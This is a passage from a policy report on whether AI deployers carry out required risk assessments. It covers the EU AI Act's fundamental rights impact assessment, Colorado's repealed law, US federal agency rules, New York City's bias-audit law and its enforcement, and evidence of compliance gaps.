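Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed this process in a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting system to satisfy outsiders, while officials went on distributing the money as before. But the staff it hired to keep up appearances believed in the system, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to use it in earnest. The study shows in detail how the change can happen, but we can't tell from one agency how often it does. If the new staff hadn't believed in the system, the agency might have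 kept up the pretense indefinitely.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), a broader study in Edelman's field, examined 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. When employers made particular people responsible for diversity, through dedicated staff, committees or plans, the share of women and Black people in management tended to rise afterwards. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did much less. This fits the idea that a policy has more effect when staff are responsible for it, although employers who appoint such staff may have been more committed to diversity from the start. Homeland Security's privacy office is a similar case.

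Outside scrutiny seems to affect whether the change happens. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance. Checking and punishing are therefore not interchangeable, unlike in the cost model, where doubling h has the same effect on a hollow form as doubling F. Voluntary paperwork is also least likely to change the organizations that most need to change.

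Examples from surgery and construction suggest that waiting alone won't make an unused record useful. The hospital in Adelaide had a complete set of records, but staff almost never completed the whole checklist until auditors started watching operations. Take 5 cards have been around since about the 1990s, and companies still seldom read them.

### Separating the causes

The clearest way to separate workload from incentives is to change one and hold the other constant, and the Take 5 trial came close to doing this. A card took the same effort in every phase, but the number of cards rose and fell with enforcement, so incentives clearly determined whether people on that site filled them out. Nobody consistently checked what the cards said in any phase. The trial therefore doesn't show whether such checks would have led to real assessments or whether the card was too generic for checks to help.

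The evidence that workload causes failures is strongest where people are already trying to do the task well. Pilots made fewer errors when a display showed them which checklist items they had completed, even though their incentives hadn't changed. The studies of hospital sign-out are weaker evidence because the hospitals changed several things at once. Lack of knowledge is a separate problem. An EU institution that left risks to people's rights out of a data protection impact assessment may have had enough time and wanted to do it well, but not known how.

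False records are the most telling sign that incentives play a part. Overwork can explain why a team skips a check, but it is a weaker explanation for a false tick, since an overworked nurse could also leave the box blank, as some in Copenhagen did. When records are almost always complete and the checks are not, something is probably rewarding complete records. But a nurse may also tick a box out of habit, or because they believe someone did the check before they came in.

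None of this supports a figure such as "60% workload and 40% incentives", and the cost model suggests that no such figure may exist. In a better experiment, an organization with many similar projects could give half of them, at random, a form that takes half the time to complete properly. Independently, it could tell half of the teams that a knowledgeable reviewer will compare their assessment with the actual project. If workload is the main cause, the shorter form should improve decisions even without a reviewer. If incentives are the main cause, the reviewer should improve decisions even with the long form. Under the cost model, however, modest changes to each might help only the teams that got both, so an organization that tried the two reforms separately would conclude that neither works.

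## What do AI laws require deployers to assess?

The main AI laws for deployers differ widely in how much work they require for an assessment and in whether anyone outside the organization looks at it.

| Rule | Who must do it | Trigger | Main contents | Who sees it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | First use of a high-risk system | Use, people affected, risks, oversight, response to harm | A national authority | Penalties vary by country |
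| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Most organizations using AI in important decisions | Use of the system, then yearly | Discrimination risks, data, performance, monitoring | Attorney general, on request | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Purpose, data, impacts, costs, independent review | Mainly the agency itself | Agency must stop using the system |
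| Canada's AIA | Federal departments | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Scored questionnaire | The public | Internal administrative measures |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Tool largely drives hiring or promotion decisions | Selection rates by sex and race | The public, in summary | Up to $1,500 per violation |
| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses and those with a lot of personal data | Automation replaces human judgment in a significant decision, among others | Purpose, data, benefits, harms, safeguards | State agency, mostly in summary | Fines per violation |

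Many AI systems in the EU also need a DPIA, because the GDPR already applies to them.

### The EU's duties for deployers

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest are used in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, hiring, credit, policing and migration.

Article 26 applies to every deployer of a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the system seems to pose a risk, the deployer must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using such a system at work. None of these duties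 requires the deployer to write a risk assessment.

Article 27, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires such an assessment (FRIA) from a smaller group of deployers. It covers bodies governed by public law, private organizations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. A public hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs with AI therefore needs a FRIA, but a supermarket chain that ranks applicants for cashier jobs with the same software does not, even though an unfair ranking could keep either applicant from getting a job. The supermarket probably needs a DPIA, though, because it uses personal data to evaluate people.

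The hospital's FRIA must contain six elements. The answers below are invented.

| Required element | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The software ranks applicants, and recruiters interview the top 30 |
| Period and frequency of use | Two years, about 20 vacancies a month |
| People likely to be affected | All applicants, including those returning from a career break |
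| Specific risks of harm to them | Applicants with gaps in their employment, more often women, may rank too low |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reads a sample of low-ranked applications every week |
| What to do if harm occurs | Applicants can complain to the head of recruitment, who can suspend the rankings |

For the fourth element, the hospital has to take into account the information that the provider must supply with the system, such as its accuracy and known risks. This should help, because the hospital doesn't know how the provider built and tested the software. But if the provider never tested how the system treats applicants with career breaks, the hospital will have to find out for itself or guess.

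The last element is weaker than its counterpart in a DPIA. A DPIA must set out measures to address the risks, whereas Article 27 requires the deployer to say what it will do if they materialize. The article also doesn't require the deployer to justify using AI, ask affected people for their views, or reject a project that is too risky. The hospital could honestly record a serious risk, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead. Discrimination law would still apply, but it would usually be enforced only after someone had noticed the harm.

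The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the information if it thinks something has changed. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. That could save a lot of work if a hundred town councils buy the same product, as one Dutch assessment of Microsoft Office served the whole central government. But a provider can't know how a particular hospital's recruiters treat the rankings, so its assessment is a poor substitute for at least the first and fifth elements.

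### Who reads a FRIA, and who can be fined

The deployer must send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the market. This authority can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It should receive every FRIA, so a deployer can't avoid submitting one by scoring the risks slightly lower, as it can with a DPIA.

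However, the authority doesn't have to approve the FRIA or even reply, and the deployer doesn't have to wait. In the cost model, notifying the authority makes a missing FRIA easier to catch, but doesn't help catch a superficial one unless someone reads it. Missing FRIAs should be easiest to spot in the public sector, because public authorities, unlike banks and insurers, must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings.

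The penalty for skipping a FRIA is uncertain. Under Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 27, which requires the FRIA, is not on the list of duties that carry this fine. Member states must penalize any infringement of the Act, so each sets its own penalty for a missing FRIA. Another paragraph of Article 99, which activeMind.legal also reproduces, lets each state decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. Since most organizations that owe a FRIA are public bodies, some countries may have no fine for most of the organizations that fail to do one.

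The European Commission's AI Office can fine organizations for breaching duties that are not on the list. But it supervises deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider, and only for certain systems, such as those built on the group's own general-purpose model. It will therefore supervise few hospitals or welfare agencies.

All these duties depend on whether the system is high-risk, and the provider usually makes that judgment first. A provider can conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people, so most software that ranks applicants shouldn't qualify. When a provider uses the exemption, its customers don't need to do a FRIA. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that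 the Commission published draft guidelines on these judgments in May 2026, after missing a February deadline.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The FRIA duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed it. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes that the law has been in force since July 27. It is separate from the proposed changes to data protection law that share its name.

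Duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas, including the FRIA, now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. According to a Council of the EU presentation, no system legally counts as high-risk in the meantime, because the rules that define high-risk systems are also postponed.

According to the law's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the compliance burden had turned out "heavier than expected". EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a European network of digital rights groups and eight other organizations, argues that the EU should have provided guidance and properly funded the authorities instead. The case for delaying the FRIA is mixed. A hospital can work out which applicants it might harm without a technical standard, but it needs an authority to send the form to and information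 that the provider has no duty to supply until the same date.

The rules for older systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. A system on the market before the new date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their providers are the exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same dates.

| Deployer and system | When a FRIA becomes due |
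|---|---|
| Welfare agency, system first sold after December 2, 2027 | Before first use |
| Welfare agency, system first sold earlier | By August 2, 2030 |
| Bank, credit-scoring system first sold after December 2, 2027 | Before first use |
| Bank, credit-scoring system first sold earlier, design unchanged | Never |

The exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model reached the EU market. A bank could therefore start using a model first marketed in 2027 in 2029 without doing a FRIA. EDRi warns that providers now have a reason to bring products to market before the deadline. Software that providers frequently redesign may soon lose the exemption, but a provider could also put off an improvement to keep it.

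Some industry groups wanted to abolish the FRIA, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), which campaigns for civil society. Instead, the amended Article 27 lets deployers refer to a DPIA, or copy in parts of it, wherever it already meets one of the FRIA's requirements. ECNL had recommended this change, which spares deployers from describing the same project twice, but EDRi fears that some will cite the DPIA and skip the rest of the FRIA.

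The weak DPIAs in the EDPS survey give that fear some basis, because a deployer that copies from such a DPIA will carry its gaps into the FRIA. EDRi also points out that automation can harm people in ways unrelated to personal data, and a DPIA may not cover those harms.

The Omnibus also made it harder to check a provider's claim that its system isn't high-risk. The Commission had proposed exempting these providers from registering in the EU database. Parliament and the Council kept the registration, but the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is available, so a hospital that doubts the claim will have to ask the provider for its reasons.

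On November 16, 2026, the European Commission published a draft FRIA template, developed with the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and accompanied by a draft explanatory notice. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until January 15, 2027, and asks deployers to test the form on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, unlike the EDPB's optional form for DPIAs. An online version is also planned. The wording of the template's questions will matter a good deal, because thousands of organizations could have to answer them.

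### Colorado's repeal

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Unlike the EU's FRIA, the law's assessment duty covered ordinary private employers. Deployers had to assess each high-risk system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance and limitations, as well as the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt under certain conditions.

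Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, warning that a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. Businesses argued that compliance costs would also fall on organizations that only buy software and know little about how it works. In 2025, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. The president criticized the law by name in a December 2025 order, and in May 2026 the state repealed the assessment duty before it took effect. The replacement, SB 189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and relies on transparency duties instead, according to Aona AI, a software vendor.

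Consumer and labor groups had resisted attempts to weaken the 2024 law, because people rarely learn that an algorithm influenced a decision about them, let alone why. Transparency helps people learn this, but it can't fully replace an assessment. A rejected applicant who gets a notice learns about one decision, but would need data on all the applicants to see whether the software rejects women twice as often as men.

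Still, it isn't clear how much protection Colorado gave up. Deployers would have written the assessments themselves, and the attorney general would have seen them only on request. Deployers that complied would also have gained a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. This would have given them a reason to do the paperwork, but Edelman's work on discrimination cases suggests that courts can accept such paperwork without asking whether it protects anyone. Because the law never took effect, no one measured its burden or benefit.

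### Governments' own systems

The White House budget office requires US federal agencies to assess their own "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Under its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, an agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk.

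Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply these practices to systems already in use and must stop using any that don't comply. In principle, having to stop using a system is a stronger sanction than a fine. But the agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can waive the requirements. As with the State Department's passport chips, much will depend on whether anyone in the agency has the job of objecting. Agencies must at least report waivers to the budget office and summarize them publicly.

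Canada's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire with about 100 items. Federal departments must complete it before they use a system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa, and must publish the results. The risk questions produce a score, which places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements. At levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision.

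The score can fall if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards. A system with 55% of the possible risk points would normally be at level III, but enough points for safeguards would bring it down to level II, where it could decide cases without a person involved. This rewards departments for adopting safeguards, but it can also reward them for exaggerating the safeguards they have. Publication is the main protection against this, since a lawyer or journalist who knows the program can challenge the answers.

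### New York and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools. An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the women's ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8.

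The audit is much narrower than a risk assessment. It covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although that might lead to a discrimination lawsuit. But the audit does produce a number that other people can question, unlike a paragraph about "possible bias". The employer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to false pollution reports in Gujarat.

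The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, but each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A year of use without an audit could therefore, in theory, cost roughly half a million dollars.

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to assess the risks of several uses of personal data. One is using automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. The business must weigh the benefits against the harms to privacy, describe its safeguards, and record whether it will go ahead and who approved the decision. It must assess new uses before starting them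 and has until the end of 2027 to assess older uses that continue.

The state's privacy agency will receive the first summaries by April 2028 and can demand the full assessments. An executive has to sign each submission under penalty of perjury, which makes it risky to report an assessment that never took place but doesn't ensure that a real one was done well. Here too, a business may avoid this part of the rule by having an employee review the software's decisions, if the employee understands the output and has the authority to overrule it.

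### Official estimates of the burden

Officials have published much less about how much work an individual assessment takes. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The estimate did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because Parliament added that duty later. California's privacy agency estimated that its new regulations would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, then lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. Those totals also cover cybersecurity audits and other duties, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of one assessment.

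The EU's trial of its draft template could provide better figures before the form becomes compulsory. If participating deployers record their hours and reviewers compare the completed forms with the actual systems, the AI Office could learn which questions take the most time and which uncover risks.

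## Have deployers carried out the AI assessments already required of them?

New York City's bias-audit law and the US government's rules for high-impact AI have both applied long enough to leave a record. The EU's FRIA has no comparable record because it isn't required yet. In both American cases, much depends on whether organizations decide the duty covers them.

### Searching for New York's bias audits

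About four months after New York began enforcing its law, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
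|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it relies on its tool heavily enough to be covered and doesn't have to disclose that decision.

When outsiders find no audit on an employer's website, the employer may therefore use no such tool, may have correctly concluded that its tool isn't covered, or may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. On the other hand, it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

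The compliance rate is very uncertain because it depends on how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools. If all of them did, the 14 posted audits would put compliance at 5%. If only one in ten did, about half complied, and if only 14 did, all of them complied.

When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but the replies don't show which, because the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another, depending on how each describes its recruiters' use of the scores. One employer posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool didn't need one. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that reduces job seekers' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claimed to give it.

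In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is nearly the reverse of compliance theater, because the work was done but not shown. Workload can't explain it, since posting a finished document takes minutes.

Fear of lawsuits can explain why an employer wouldn't publish its audit. Under a federal rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. An employer that publishes such a result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and the city's law offers no protection. Lawyers may reasonably judge that a federal discrimination case would be a greater danger than the city's fines. The factories that deceived their buyers' auditors had a similar problem, because an honest record could harm them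 more than a missing one.

### What the published audits contain

The first audits to appear looked suspiciously good. The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 of these ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market would score below 0.8. One employer had taken its report down before the students began searching. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups, though the employer may have removed the report only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

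A larger collection of audits had less favorable results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours tracking down 44 reports, which covered 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to put the audit in the 53%. Still, a fair number of employers published unfavorable numbers, so selective publication can't be the full explanation.

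The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there are too few real cases to analyze, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In one example, the applicants were fictitious and their scores came from a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. An audit of random numbers can't show how a tool treats real applicants, but an employer can post it and appear to have met the requirement.

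Three-quarters of the reports used data from actual hiring. But the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. The source matters because employers set different cutoffs. A hospital that interviews the top 10% of applicants can get very different ratios from one that uses the same software but interviews the top half.

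The most common gap was missing information about the applicants. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had evaluated, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. In the earlier example, the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. If there were 50 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women the tool had rejected, the women's ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.43.

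Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, which unrealistically puts every unidentified applicant in the same group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unidentified applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure was 28%. These figures don't establish that the tools discriminate, but they do mean that a reader can't rule out discrimination from a ratio of 0.85.

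Other faults look more like confusion than evasion, since they do the employer little good. Over half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when every group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing that comparison group. In addition, 86% of the audits omitted the required date of the tool's first use. A standard form would probably fix both problems.

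The law also requires a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have dropped their tools or posted the new report somewhere else, so this is weak evidence of how many skipped the new audit.

### How the city enforced its law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential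 cases.

Nobody has established that all 17 potential violations broke the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that they concerned such things as the quality of the audit, the independence of the auditor and how the employer had posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) The department took the 32 companies, they write, from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It was therefore checking employers that had at least posted something, and was unlikely to find those that had ignored the law.

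The department relied on complaints to find those. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if the hotline had worked, few people would have known to call, because applicants who get no notice usually don't know that software ranked the applications.

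Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received many complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). These handicaps were real, but they don't fully excuse the department's review of the 32 companies. When deciding whether those companies had broken the law, the department could have used its formal workbook for such investigations and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither.

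The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and review audits more thoroughly. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why so few people complained. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the law lets employers exempt themselves in private, so there would be little such evidence unless the department looked for it.

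The Comptroller concluded that the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative but that the department rarely did so, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power. If the Comptroller is right, the city could learn a lot by asking a random sample of employers with no published audit what software they use and how they use it.

The department now has more capacity to do that. Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* reports that the mayor's office has pledged 180 more positions over three years to the department, which has long been short of staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a reputation for aggressive enforcement and that there is a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's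 early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The low numbers from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what employers will do in 2027.

### Federal agencies at the April 2026 deadline

The federal rule makes it harder for agencies to stay silent, because they must publish inventories of their AI uses and report on the high-impact ones. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had met the April 3 deadline and checked the answers against the inventories.

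| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Filled in all nine compliance fields, withdrew or retired four uses |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance, paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported compliance, but its inventory showed unfinished work |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements, listed no appeal process |
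| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Had not met all requirements, reclassified another system |
| Energy | 2 in use before the deadline | Reclassified both |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Nothing to assess, by their own account |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | Did not reply or post an updated inventory |

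Veterans Affairs has the strongest record, although it had by far the most work to do, with 90 systems compared with one or two at some other agencies. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Its record suggests that workload isn't the main obstacle, but Veterans Affairs may also have more staff for this work, and hospitals are used to testing equipment before they rely on it. The completed fields show only what the agency recorded, not how well anyone tested the systems.

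A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but according to the agency's inventory, staff were still developing the monitoring and nobody had completed the independent review. A reporter was able to notice the discrepancy because NASA had disclosed these gaps in the inventory.

The agencies that gave no update include some whose AI could do the most harm. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the required information in the department's January 2026 AI inventory, but the entries contained little about how well the immigration enforcement tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions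 Remain* (2026).

Homeland Security had an excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was not good enough, since people had known the deadline was coming. Agencies had a full year's notice, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that they had really had about two years, because the previous administration set similar requirements in March 2024. A shortage of staff may therefore explain the missed deadline better than a shortage of time. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, the IT workforce has shrunk by 16% since the start of the current administration, according to a watchdog's memo reported by FedScoop.

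### Reclassified and unlisted systems

An agency can avoid the assessment by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The Energy Department did this with both high-impact systems it was using, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did it with an AI-powered system for managing records. All three changes appeared in the inventories the agencies posted around the deadline.

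The new labels may well be correct, even though the timing looks bad. An office assistant that drafts emails and summarizes documents isn't usually a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, and whoever first labeled it high-impact may have been overcautious. People have little reason to revisit a cautious label until they face a deadline for the work it requires. But an agency trying to avoid that work would also change the label, so we can't tell from the change alone which happened.

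The Small Business Administration (SBA) is a clearer case of misclassification. It identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, and in September 2026 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that the agency had no process for identifying them. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot program, missing from the inventory, that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed because the model could flag a business owner's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a process for identifying high-impact uses.

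The SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, although the law required one each year, and its first appeared in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency failed at the earliest step, recognizing that an assessment was due. It had not started one, so it cannot have failed because the assessment was too long or too confusing.

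Agencies can also ask for a waiver, but they hardly ever do. FedScoop found one in use, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need to review it. To get a waiver, an agency has to argue that the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations. Reclassifying a system removes the same duties without that argument, so the low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies are doing the required assessments.

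The IRS policy on AI could limit this, because when an official finds that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, someone else reviews the finding and can override it. But the policy also gives the agency another way to avoid some of the required safeguards, by certifying pilot projects to go ahead without them. Outsiders also can't see much of the agency's AI use. Of the 126 AI uses that the IRS had in June 2025, 65 were either too sensitive for the public inventory or exempt as research and development, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026).

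State and city governments have similar gaps. A state audit found that New York's Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition system from AI review (Werner 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*). Another audit criticized how New York City manages its own AI, in part because the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use (City & State 2026). The city requires private employers to get bias audits, but risk assessments of its own systems are voluntary.

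### Checks without records at the IRS

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that IRS program managers and data scientists said they had checked the quality of the data in their AI projects. But the inspector general for tax administration looked at five AI uses and found documents describing the tests for only one. Hospitals had the opposite problem, often recording checks that nobody had done. IRS managers agreed that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

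The checks may have been good, but the evidence for them is what staff told an inspector, and people tend to overstate how carefully they follow procedures. Without a record, nobody can repeat a test when the data change, and a new employee can't learn what their predecessor checked. Paperwork has a use here that it lacked on the construction site, where the crew standing next to the hazard had little need to write it down.

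The IRS also said that it would finish impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems it was already using. That is seven months after the deadline, which implies that the agency kept using systems it should have either assessed or switched off. The duty to stop using an unassessed system is weaker than it looks, because the agency responsible for switching the system off is also the one that would lose it.

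The IRS's problem seems to be mostly its priorities, perhaps made worse by a staff shortage. GAO also pointed to gaps in staff skills. Unclear scope is a less likely explanation because the agency had already accepted that these systems were high-impact.

### Tools that organizations stopped using

The duties have had some effect on which systems people use. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage of development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory. In New York, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, to comply with the law.

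None of these organizations is on record as having stopped using a tool because an assessment found a danger. They may have stopped because they couldn't finish the assessment in time or because the tool wasn't worth the trouble. That can still be a good outcome. If a hiring tool saves too little effort to justify an annual audit, applicants probably lose little when it is dropped. But the same pressure could remove a useful medical tool because its owners lacked the staff to assess it in time, and the public inventories would record both cases in the same way.

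Wright and colleagues think New York's law is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. They also point out that using fewer algorithms reduces algorithmic bias but not necessarily discrimination, since the human recruiters who take over have biases too. No law requires employers to publish selection rates for human recruiters' decisions, so a rejected applicant can't find out whether the change helped.

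## Can better forms and AI drafting tools cut the work without emptying the assessment?

A standard form would help with some of the faults in New York's bias audits, but many deployers also need guidance on how to assess risks. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many of those who build, sell and use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess its risks to people's rights systematically. A good form or drafting tool could supply some of that knowledge as well as save time.

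### What practitioners ask for

Researchers have been designing such forms with their users for years. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They concluded that a checklist could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process and empower individual employees already pressing for fairness. They warned that people may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs.

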